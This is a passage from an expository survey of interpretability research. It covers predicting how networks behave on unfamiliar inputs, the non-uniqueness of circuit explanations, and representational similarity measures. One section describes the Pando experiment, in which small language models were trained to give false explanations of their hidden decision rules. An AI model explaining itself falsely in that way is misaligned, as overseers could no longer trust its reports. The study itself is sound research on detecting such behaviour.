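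The researchers also compared the flag with evidence that is easier to obtain. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One alternative method used only the network's depth, number of heads and weight decay. Another used five general statistics of the attention weights, such as the largest weight, without reference to violations.

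| Evidence about the network | Other networks with the same settings available | Settings never seen before |
|---|---|---|
| A head that tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

An engineer who has already tested similar networks can therefore predict behaviour better from the training settings than from the attention patterns. When the combination of settings is new, they are almost useless for prediction, but the attention patterns still help.

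Running each network on a few strings like `())(()` and checking its output takes even less work. Inspecting the internals is useful only if nobody knows which new inputs to try, but Li and colleagues knew both rules before they looked for heads that matched one of them. The five statistics don't require knowing the rules, but fitting a predictor to them required other networks whose behavior on the new strings was already known.

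### Turning statements into questions

The researchers repeated the study with 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. A model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

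All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences and differed essentially only in their seeds, so the training settings could not help predict which rule a model would follow on new sentences. The researchers flagged 59 models in which an early head put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of these, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and the flagged group included 85% of all the models that did. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the 79 models followed that rule, so using the flag was only modestly better than always guessing it. The flag's AUROC was 0.76.

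The interpretation of these heads is also less certain than their name, "Main Auxiliary-Detecting", implies. In every familiar sentence the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that detects the first auxiliary would pass the same test. The heads' association with the main-clause rule is an observed fact about this population of models that nobody could have deduced from the attention pattern alone.

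### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues replaced all attention weights with equal ones to test whether the parentheses networks used the heads that tracked violations. If a head helps carry out the nesting rule, removing its attention pattern should produce fewer nesting answers.

The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always gave more weight to violations, and networks with them gave fewer nesting answers after the change, as expected. Sign-matching heads gave more weight to violations only if the string's last position was itself a violation, which is never true of the new strings. Networks with these heads gave more nesting answers after the change, so the heads apparently suppressed the nesting rule, even though they were about as strongly associated with it as violation-detecting heads were. Changing one head at a time, or using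 average weights instead of equal ones, led to the same conclusion.

For this finding, the researchers sorted the heads by their behavior on the new strings, whereas the forecast relies on their behavior on familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations on the new ones. When the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, equalizing attention tended to reduce nesting answers for both types. The heads behind the forecast may therefore support the rule more often than the headline result suggests.

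In the question-forming models, the flagged heads predicted use of the main-clause rule but weren't necessary for it. Equalizing their attention changed how often the models used the rule by less than one percentage point on average.

The intervention lowered the parentheses networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but its effect on new strings was often large. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. The researchers suggest that backup components make up for the loss on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. The heads would have seemed unimportant if tested only on familiar strings, so the swaps used in causal abstraction may also understate a component's importance when they involve only familiar inputs.

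### Checking the mechanism on each new input

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answer to a particular prompt is correct. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024.

One of their tasks is to complete a story such as "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to". The answer is Anna, the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that language models work out whether this name came first or second and then copy the name from that position. The method called counterfactual simulation checks whether the model still does this:

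1. Use swaps between familiar prompts to find the part of the model's activity that carries the position.
2. Run the model on a new prompt, for instance one with the names of Chinese poets, and record that part.
3. Paste the recording into the model's runs on familiar prompts that it answered correctly. If the new prompt's answer came first, the model should now give the first name in each of those stories.
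4. Use the share of swaps that work as the score for the new answer.

A low score suggests that the model failed to compute the position, so its answer to the new prompt is probably wrong.

Value probing uses the same part of the activity. The researchers train a simple classifier on familiar prompts to read the position from it, then use the classifier's confidence on the new prompt as the score. A reading of 98% "first" suggests that the model computed a clear value, while 55% suggests that it did not. This method takes less compute because it avoids the repeated runs, but it was usually less accurate.

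Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, changing each task's prompts in two ways. The changes made the model less accurate but did not change the correct way to solve the task. Half of the answers in each test were correct. The researchers compared the methods with the model's confidence and with probes, which are classifiers trained to recognize correct answers from the model's activity without knowledge of the mechanism. The table gives AUROC scores for one change per task.

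| Task | Change to the prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the name mentioned once | Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Different currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Name a city's country | Examples all from one country | 0.931 | 0.858 |
| Answer exam questions (MMLU) | Extra misleading option | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Refuse to identify Harry Potter passages | Reworded request | 0.772 | 0.739 |

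Counterfactual simulation had the highest score for eight of the ten changes. Its score also fell less as the changes became more severe. For the cities task, the researchers chose examples from various countries. On examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy stayed near 90%, and both simulation and the best confidence score reached 0.93. On examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score dropped to 0.74, while simulation stayed at 0.93.

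The advantage was small or absent where researchers knew little about the mechanism. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism researchers know for all of them picks an option from the list. With ordinary MMLU prompts, simulation scored 0.785 and the model's confidence scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues conclude that methods based on mechanism have no advantage over confidence on this task.

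Their method is also less of a forecast than the one for parentheses. It needs the new prompt and the activity that the prompt produces, so it can't be used to predict which kinds of prompt will cause errors. It could still help someone decide whether to trust an answer by warning them of a possible error. A behavioral test can't replace it for this purpose, because testing requires knowing the right answer.

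### Ranking image classifiers by their circuits

An engineer choosing among several networks only needs to know which will do best on new inputs. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) propose ranking the networks by a Circuit Alignment Score. The score is based on the idea that a network that uses the same circuit to recognize dogs in photographs and in paintings will probably recognize them in sketches too.

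They first add small trainable layers to a pretrained network and train these on labeled images in several styles. They then switch off individual units to see which ones matter most for each class in each style, and how strongly these units affect each other. This gives a circuit for dogs in photographs, another for dogs in paintings, and so on. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another, and there are c classes, then

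score = (1/c)·Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1)))·Σ Sᵢⱼ, with the second sum over i ≠ j.

Suppose the similarity between styles is 0.9 for dogs and 0.7 for guitars, and the two comparisons of dogs with guitars give 0.3 and 0.1. The score is the average of the first pair minus the average of the second, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It falls if a class's circuit changes with the style, or if different classes share a circuit.

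The researchers computed the circuit score for 48 classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training objectives and three forms of regularization. On PACS, whose images come in four styles, they trained the classifiers on three styles and tested them on the fourth. The rank correlation between the circuit score and accuracy on the fourth style averaged 0.88. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images in the familiar styles, 0.72 for a method based on agreement between networks, and 0.58 for CKA, a measure of how similar representations are. On two image sets with more classes, the circuit score's correlation was 0.82 and 0.79.

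Banerjee and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee that the ranking by circuit score will match the ranking by accuracy as the number of styles grows. They prove one step of it. If two networks' average scores differ by m, and the difference varies between styles with standard deviation σ, then M randomly chosen styles will put the two in the wrong order with probability at most σ²/(M·m²). When σ equals m, this bound is 33% for three styles and 1% for a hundred.

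This step concerns only the reliability of the score. The link to accuracy comes from an assumption, called monotonicity, that if one network is more accurate than another across all styles, its average circuit score is also higher. This assumption already contains most of what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The researchers don't prove it, and they acknowledge that it holds only approximately in their own results. If it is false for some pair of networks, measuring more styles will make the score more likely to rank them in the wrong order.

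They do prove that a network with perfect accuracy in every style must have circuits that are partly shared between styles, but the proof doesn't cover networks that make errors. It also requires that, for every class, some image could belong to both styles, which is hard to believe of photographs and sketches.

The paper describes the score as a prediction from weights alone. It needs no images in the new style, but it needs labeled images in several other styles to train the added layers and find the circuits. With only one familiar style, there are no styles to compare, and the rank correlation was only about 0.4 to 0.5. Much of the predictive power may therefore come from information about how each network performs when the style changes. Someone with the same labeled images could test this directly by training on two styles and measuring accuracy on the third. This would take extra training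 runs but would show how much the circuits add.

It's also unclear how well the score distinguishes networks that differ only in their seeds, because Banerjee and colleagues fixed the seed and varied the design of the 48 classifiers. The training objectives formed clear groups, so some of the correlation may reflect which objective a network had. But the score still ranked networks well within each architecture and within each objective, which suggests that the objective doesn't explain all of the correlation. The accuracies may not come from the same 48 trained networks, since a footnote gives their source as DomainBed, a public code repository.

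### Recovering a hidden rule from ten answers

In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues gave the rival method the same examples of behavior as the methods that look inside the model. They trained 720 copies of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or flagging policy violations. Each case had ten fields, such as a car's brand, price and mileage. Each copy learned its own hidden rule, a decision tree that used one to four of the fields.

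The researchers also taught a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully and another third to give a false explanation that cited irrelevant fields. The remaining third had no training in explanation.

A stronger language model, GPT-5.1, then received ten of a model's decisions and tried to state the rule behind them. Another model applied the stated rule to 90 further cases. In some trials GPT-5.1 also received either the original model's own explanations or the output of one interpretability tool. The table gives the average percentage of the 90 decisions predicted correctly.

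| Evidence added to the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if a field's representation changed slightly. Relevance patching refines this measure. When explanations were absent or false, these two tools added roughly three to five percentage points. There was no reliable gain from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features that people can label, or from circuit tracing, which maps how such features affect one another. When the models explained themselves truthfully,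 asking them worked better than any tool.

The researchers have a plausible explanation for the difference. They measured how much additional variation in each tool's scores was explained by whether a field was part of the hidden rule. The figure was 56% for relevance patching, 19% for gradients, and about 2% or less for the sparse autoencoder methods. The sparse autoencoder methods mostly detected that the model represented a car's brand, which it does whether or not the brand affects its decision.

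Even the successful tools revealed only part of the rule. For rules with four fields, relevance patching raised GPT-5.1's score for naming the right fields, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 34% to 57%. But its prediction accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%, because it also had to find the exact thresholds and how the fields combined. The advantage was largest, about ten points, when GPT-5.1 saw only three decisions, and it shrank as GPT-5.1 saw more.

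A stronger behavioral baseline removes much of the gain. Zhong and colleagues tried a simple program that generates many decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten decisions and takes a majority vote. Without using the model's internals, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. Relevance patching beat it by about three points in the first two and by only 0.2 points in the third. The program has an advantage because it considers only decision trees, and the true rule is one. But the result suggests that the tools helped partly by guiding the choice among rules that fit the data, which a good inductive bias can also do.

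The 90 cases came from the same pool as the ten, so *Pando* tests prediction on untried inputs but not on a new distribution. The setting is also easy in some ways, because the fields are explicit and the rules are short. The models are small, and GPT-5.1 may have made poor use of some tools' long outputs. Still, an AI agent that spent about 25 hours trying 78 variants of the method improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

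### Whether a predictive feature must be causal

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict how it will behave. A feature that merely accompanies correct answers on familiar inputs might stop doing so when the inputs change. Li and colleagues reply that a feature can be a useful sign of a rule without helping to carry it out. They compare this with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers, although the hair doesn't affect the drug.

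Researchers disagree partly because they are predicting different things. When they compare many networks, a harmless by-product of training can indicate that a network has learned a rule, because the same training process can produce both. But if the by-product is the same for every input, it can't help predict which of a single network's answers are right.

The evidence on each side is weaker than the claims. In Huang and colleagues' study, the advantage of counterfactual simulation could come from the swapping method as well as the choice of feature. A fairer comparison applies the same kind of probe to causal and background features. The causal features did better for seven of the ten changes, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers reworded the story about the two names, the background features scored 0.749 and the causal features 0.665, and in the other two cases the background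 features were ahead by a point or less. Causal features were therefore usually more reliable, but background features also worked.

Some features in early layers had strong causal effects on the model's answers but still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes these features correctly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

The opposing claim, that a predictive head can suppress its rule, rests on heads sorted by their behavior on new strings. The question-forming models are a better example of prediction without causation, since removing the flagged heads' attention patterns changed almost nothing, although backup components could have hidden the heads' contribution. *Pando* lends some support to Huang and colleagues, because the tools that helped were those that measured a field's influence on the decision.

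An experiment could settle the matter by comparing causal and non-causal features that predict equally well to begin with:

1. Train several hundred networks on examples that fit two rules, changing only the seed.
2. In half of the networks, find pairs of internal features that predict the rule equally well, where interventions on familiar inputs show that the network uses one feature and not the other. Remove possible backups at the same time, so that they can't hide an effect.
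3. Fix the predictions for the remaining networks, and for networks trained with different depths and weight decay, before running any of them on new inputs.
4. Read both features in the same way, and compare them with the training settings and with a few well-chosen test inputs.
5. Repeat the comparison within single networks, using features that predict which individual answers are correct.

If the causal features stay accurate under new training settings and new kinds of input while the non-causal features do not, Huang and colleagues are right. If both kinds stay equally accurate, a predictive feature need not be causal. The result could also be mixed, with non-causal features predicting a network's rule but not its individual errors.

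Li and colleagues' existing networks aren't enough to answer this question. Their flag became less accurate under unfamiliar training settings, but they don't report whether violation-detecting heads were more reliable there than sign-matching ones. Only 17% of the networks with heads that tracked violations on familiar strings had a violation-detecting head, so a convincing comparison would probably need more networks.

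## Whether an explanation holds beyond the inputs it was fitted on

The forecasting studies relied on descriptions of mechanisms that researchers had worked out from familiar inputs. Such a description is a simplified model of the network. It can match the network on the inputs used to fit it and be wrong about others, just as a network can match its training data and fail on other data.

### How researchers fit an explanation

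*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats interpretability as a fitting problem, which has four steps:

1. Choose some inputs and some questions about the network, such as which class it ranks first, or how its output changes when someone switches off a neuron.
2. Choose which explanations to consider, such as all circuits with at most 5% of the network's connections.
3. Choose a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's.
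4. Look for the explanation e with the lowest average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

Interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e) when the questions are swaps and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

L(e) depends only on the inputs chosen in step 1. In the earlier two-neuron network g, for example, a circuit made of the first neuron alone has zero error on inputs up to 1 but gives the wrong output at x = 3.

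An explanation can fit well even when there is no mechanism to find. The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Similarly, a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activity of a BERT with random weights.

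### Simplified models that mislead

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how well simplified versions of a network match the original on new inputs. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict closing brackets, each of which must match the most recent bracket still open. After `([]{`, for example, the only correct closing bracket is `}`.

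The networks were perfect on bracket patterns they had seen in training and nearly perfect on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention head. A head computes where to attend by comparing lists of numbers called keys and queries, which here had 32 dimensions. One method kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training strings. Another grouped them into clusters and replaced each key or query with the center of its cluster.

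The simplified network with four dimensions matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost all correct. A version with eight dimensions failed on some deeper strings, at depths 11 and 12, that the original handled correctly. Anyone who relied on these versions would have underestimated how well the original generalized.

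The likely reason is that the simplified versions kept only coarse features. They captured whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is often enough to find the right partner in a short string, but they lost the weaker signals needed to tell depth 4 from depth 6.

A third method, which used no data, led to the opposite mistake. It put all of the head's attention on the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on every test except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate.

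Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer transformers trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but about as well on deeply nested Java as on other Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. On characters that the original predicted correctly, simplifying one particular head cut agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

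These models were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger gaps. Refitting the explanation may close these gaps. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a toy experiment in which the error of a fixed explanation grew steadily as the inputs moved away from the training distribution, while an adapted explanation stayed close to the network. But engineers can adapt an explanation only to a shift they know about.

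### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

A single network can also have many explanations that all fit perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

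They first looked for circuits that compute XOR on their own and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neuron's activity. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Starting from the algorithm didn't identify a single explanation. The researchers took two formulas for XOR and searched the network for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They found 159 ways to match a formula to the network with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

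As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

Larger models have rival explanations too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subnetworks of a language model that both perform perfectly on the task of giving the name mentioned only once in a story. They share only 4.1% of their combined parts.

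These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Many of the 45,543 may therefore predict the same outputs everywhere. But some rivals don't, as a network built by hand can show. It has four neurons,

p = relu(a − b), q = relu(b − a), r = relu(a + b), s = relu(a + b − 1),

and answers "yes" if p + q + r − 2s is more than 0.5. The neurons p and q form one circuit, which follows the formula "a and not b, or b and not a". The neurons r and s form another, which follows "a or b, but not both". The table gives each circuit's score and answer when it runs alone.

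| Inputs (a, b) | p + q | r − 2s | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1, yes | 1, yes | 2, yes |
| (1, 1) | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0, no | 1, yes | 1, yes |
| (2, 0) | 2, yes | 0, no | 2, yes |

Both circuits give the network's answer on all four ordinary inputs, but each gives it on only one of the last two.

### The same problem one level up

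According to the algorithmic view, the mechanism could settle what a list of past outputs leaves open. But in the XOR example, both circuits fit the familiar inputs and disagree on new ones, so Goodman's riddle can arise again for the mechanism itself.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. The two XOR circuits have two neurons each, and Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their networks. They also ask whether uniqueness matters, since an explanation can be useful without being unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics are based on different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Rival explanations of a network would be equally harmless if they always made the same predictions.

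Researchers can also run almost any test on a network immediately, whereas someone wondering about the color of future emeralds has to wait. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the class of explanations if it is so flexible that many fit, and using more discriminating tests if the network contains several pathways that could each produce the answer alone. For the XOR network, comparing scores instead of answers is enough to show that neither circuit is the complete mechanism, because on (0, 1) the network's score is 2 and each circuit's is 1.

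### When different circuits do the same thing

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found different circuits for the same task that mostly agree on new inputs. They studied how Pythia language models copy from earlier text. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to repeat the target word. The researchers made five sets of prompts that differed in how common their words were. They ran a circuit search three times on each set for each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

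The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, two circuits from the same set of words shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different sets shared 36.6%. Most of the variation therefore came from the search rather than from how common the words were.

To find out whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections found for every set of words and added those found for only one set. If the added connections were specialized, they should have improved accuracy mainly on their own set. But the average improvement on the other sets was 81% to 97% as large, depending on the model. They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by running them on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue.

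Complete circuits did not always transfer so well. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The model was at least 92.9% accurate on both, so a researcher relying on the circuits found with common words would have wrongly predicted many failures on rarer words.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) addresses the same question with its own measurements and reaches the opposite answer, that its rival circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

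### Circuits that fail on a variant of the task

The disagreement may partly reflect the choice of task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three language models and tested it on related variants. Their measure of success was faithfulness,

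f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the lead of the correct answer over a wrong one, and "nothing" means the model with every part of the circuit disabled. If the lead is 5 for the whole model, −1 for nothing and 3 for the circuit, then f = 4/6, or about 0.67.

A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

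| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the name mentioned once | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Say what is in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Add two or more numbers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continue a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Every transfer succeeded on repeated sequences, which closely resemble Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task. The box task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly describe that task. Some of its failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

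Using more varied examples to find a circuit can hide this problem. When Rai and colleagues used an equal mix of addition and box questions, they found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The mixed circuit combined parts of two mechanisms, so its high scores were not evidence that the model used one mechanism for both tasks.

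Successful transfer to new questions also doesn't show that the neurons involved hold the knowledge needed to answer them. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while doing this to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, setting the same chosen neurons to zero reduced the lead by 24%. But replacing their activity with values recorded on other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that it carried information about any particular country.

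Yavuz then tried two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). When Yavuz pasted in the activity of 12 neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is, the model preferred "Simba". Pasting in activity this way changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while using random neurons never did.

These neurons were far more specific. They typically reduced the correct answer's lead by 150% to 190% on the question for which Yavuz had chosen them, where any reduction over 100% changes the answer. On other two-step questions, the reduction was only 9% to 18%. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change the answer alone. The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model, but it suggests that a group of neurons that explains one answer well can reveal little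 about the answers to other questions.

### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tried to make circuits less dependent on the examples used to find them. Their method works with any circuit search:

1. Delete each example with a fixed probability p, such as 60%.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this many times. The researchers used 1,000 random deletions.
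4. Keep a component only if it would appear in more than a share τ of such runs, such as 95%, with 99.9% confidence.

The researchers prove that the decision to include a component would stay the same after any r changes to the examples, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example and

r = ln(1.5 − τ)/ln p, rounded down.

For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 this gives r = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would raise r to 59 but leave only 1% of the data for the search.

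The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, so Anani and colleagues tested new inputs separately. They found circuits for 100 classes of ImageNet photographs in the image classifier ResNet-101, then measured how often each circuit recognized images of its own class. The table gives the best average accuracy over all circuit sizes, in percent.

| Images | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
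|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| ImageNet-C, with noise, blur and similar damage | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| OOD-CV, with unusual poses and settings | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| ImageNet-A, chosen because classifiers fail on them | 7 | 60 | 94 |

The certified circuits were also smaller. On ImageNet they kept 34% of the network's channels, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits.

However, high accuracy on this test is poor evidence that a circuit explains the network. The test for a crocodile circuit contains only crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the network 7%. Both were therefore right on at most 7% of images and both wrong on at most 6%, so a researcher who used the circuits to predict the network's answers would have been wrong on at least 87% of images. Friedman and colleagues'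 third method had the same fault in a milder form.

The proofs in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* cover new inputs, but only those close to a given input. Anani and colleagues note that the method is also limited to small models and simple image sets because it relies on exact verifiers.

### Judging explanations by their predictions

Several researchers argue that prediction should be the main test of an explanation. Li and colleagues propose forecasting a network's behavior on unseen inputs as a goal separate from forecasting its response to interventions. Lee and colleagues add that interpretability claims should be reproducible. A circuit fails this standard if a second search returns a different circuit.

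*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the standard with a prediction by Charles Darwin. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimeters long, and inferred that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. The paper is mainly about theories of how training shapes a network, but the same standard applies to explanations of a trained network.

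Researchers still have to run the network to check such predictions, but they can compare rival explanations to find inputs worth testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* advises researchers to report every explanation that fits equally well, and suggests choosing the questions that best separate them. For example, the two XOR circuits disagree at (0.5, 0.5), but someone who knew only the network's outputs on the four ordinary inputs would have had no reason to try that one.

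The method works only if one of the explanations is right. Testing (0.5, 0.5) would eliminate the circuit made of p and q and leave the one made of r and s, which gives the wrong prediction at (2, 0).

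## Whether similar representations mean similar behaviour

To compare two networks' circuits, researchers first have to find them, and a search can return many circuits that fit. A quicker method is to run both networks on the same inputs and measure how similar their internal activity is, without working out what any part of it does. Depending on the measure and on what the later layers do with the activity, a high similarity score may or may not mean that the networks process information in the same way and will behave alike. Researchers often treat it as a sign of both.

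### Similarity matrices, CKA and stitching

Two networks may differ in how many neurons they have and how those neurons are ordered, so comparing them neuron by neuron seldom makes sense. A representational similarity matrix instead compares inputs with each other. Let H be a table of activity with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each entry of the matrix HHᵀ is the dot product of the rows for two inputs. The entry is large if the inputs produce strong activity in the same pattern and zero if their patterns are perpendicular.

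Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) reduces the comparison of two networks to one number. If X and Y are their activity tables, with each neuron's average subtracted, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices, read as long lists of numbers, and it runs from 0 to 1. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, point out that rotating, reflecting or shifting a representation leaves CKA unchanged, as does multiplying all of it by one constant. Stretching some directions more than others does change it.

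Two small linear networks show the effect of stretching. Network A multiplies its two inputs by hidden weights (1, 1) and then by output weights (1, 1). Network B uses hidden weights (10, 0.1) and output weights (0.1, 10). Both return exactly the two numbers they receive. On whitened inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1,

CKA = (10² + 0.1²) / (√(1² + 1²) · √(100² + 0.01²)) ≈ 0.71,

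although the outputs never differ. The similarity matrices show why. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the entry is 0 in A and 99.99 in B, where each input's similarity to itself is 100.01. The second coordinate is almost invisible in B's hidden layer until the output weights restore it.

CKA also doesn't depend on anything after the layer it measures. If we changed A's output weights to (−1, −1), every output would change sign, but the CKA between the changed network and the original A would still be 1.

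Model stitching does involve the later layers. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) describes it as feeding the activity from one network's early layers into another network's later layers, usually through a small trainable connecting layer, and measuring how well the combination performs. Feeding A's activity directly into B's output weights would give (0.1x₁, 10x₂). A connecting layer that multiplies the two values by 10 and 0.1 corrects this completely, so A and B count as equivalent under stitching. Stitching ignores any activity that the later layers don't use, and its result depends on how flexible the connecting layer is.

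### Same function, different representation, and the reverse

Braun, Grant and Saxe proved in *Not all solutions are created equal* that, in linear networks with one hidden layer, either function or representation can change while the other stays the same. They found all the weight settings that give the lowest possible error on a training set. Unless these weights meet further conditions, the hidden activity can take almost any form. In one demonstration, the activity for items in a small hierarchy traced the shape of an elephant while the outputs stayed correct. They also reshaped a ReLU network's activity for 1,024 images of handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants, without changing the label the network gave to any training image.

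They then showed that noise in the weights restricts this freedom. If we add small independent errors to every weight in A and B, the expected squared error is proportional to the sum of the squared hidden and output weights, which is 4 for A and about 200 for B. The networks least sensitive to such noise all have the same similarity matrix, which the training data determine. Noise in the inputs doesn't restrict the freedom, because its effect depends only on the overall function, so A and B pass on the same noise. Requiring low error on new data doesn't restrict it either.

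Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. When they trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, they found six solutions in two families, and similarity matrices from different families were nearly uncorrelated. The families also compute different functions away from the XOR inputs, so the low correlation alone does not show that representation can vary independently of function. But with extra neurons, networks that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated matrices, and networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones.

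The two XOR circuits from the earlier hand-built network show how this can happen. As separate networks, they are

F(a, b) = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a),

G(a, b) = relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1).

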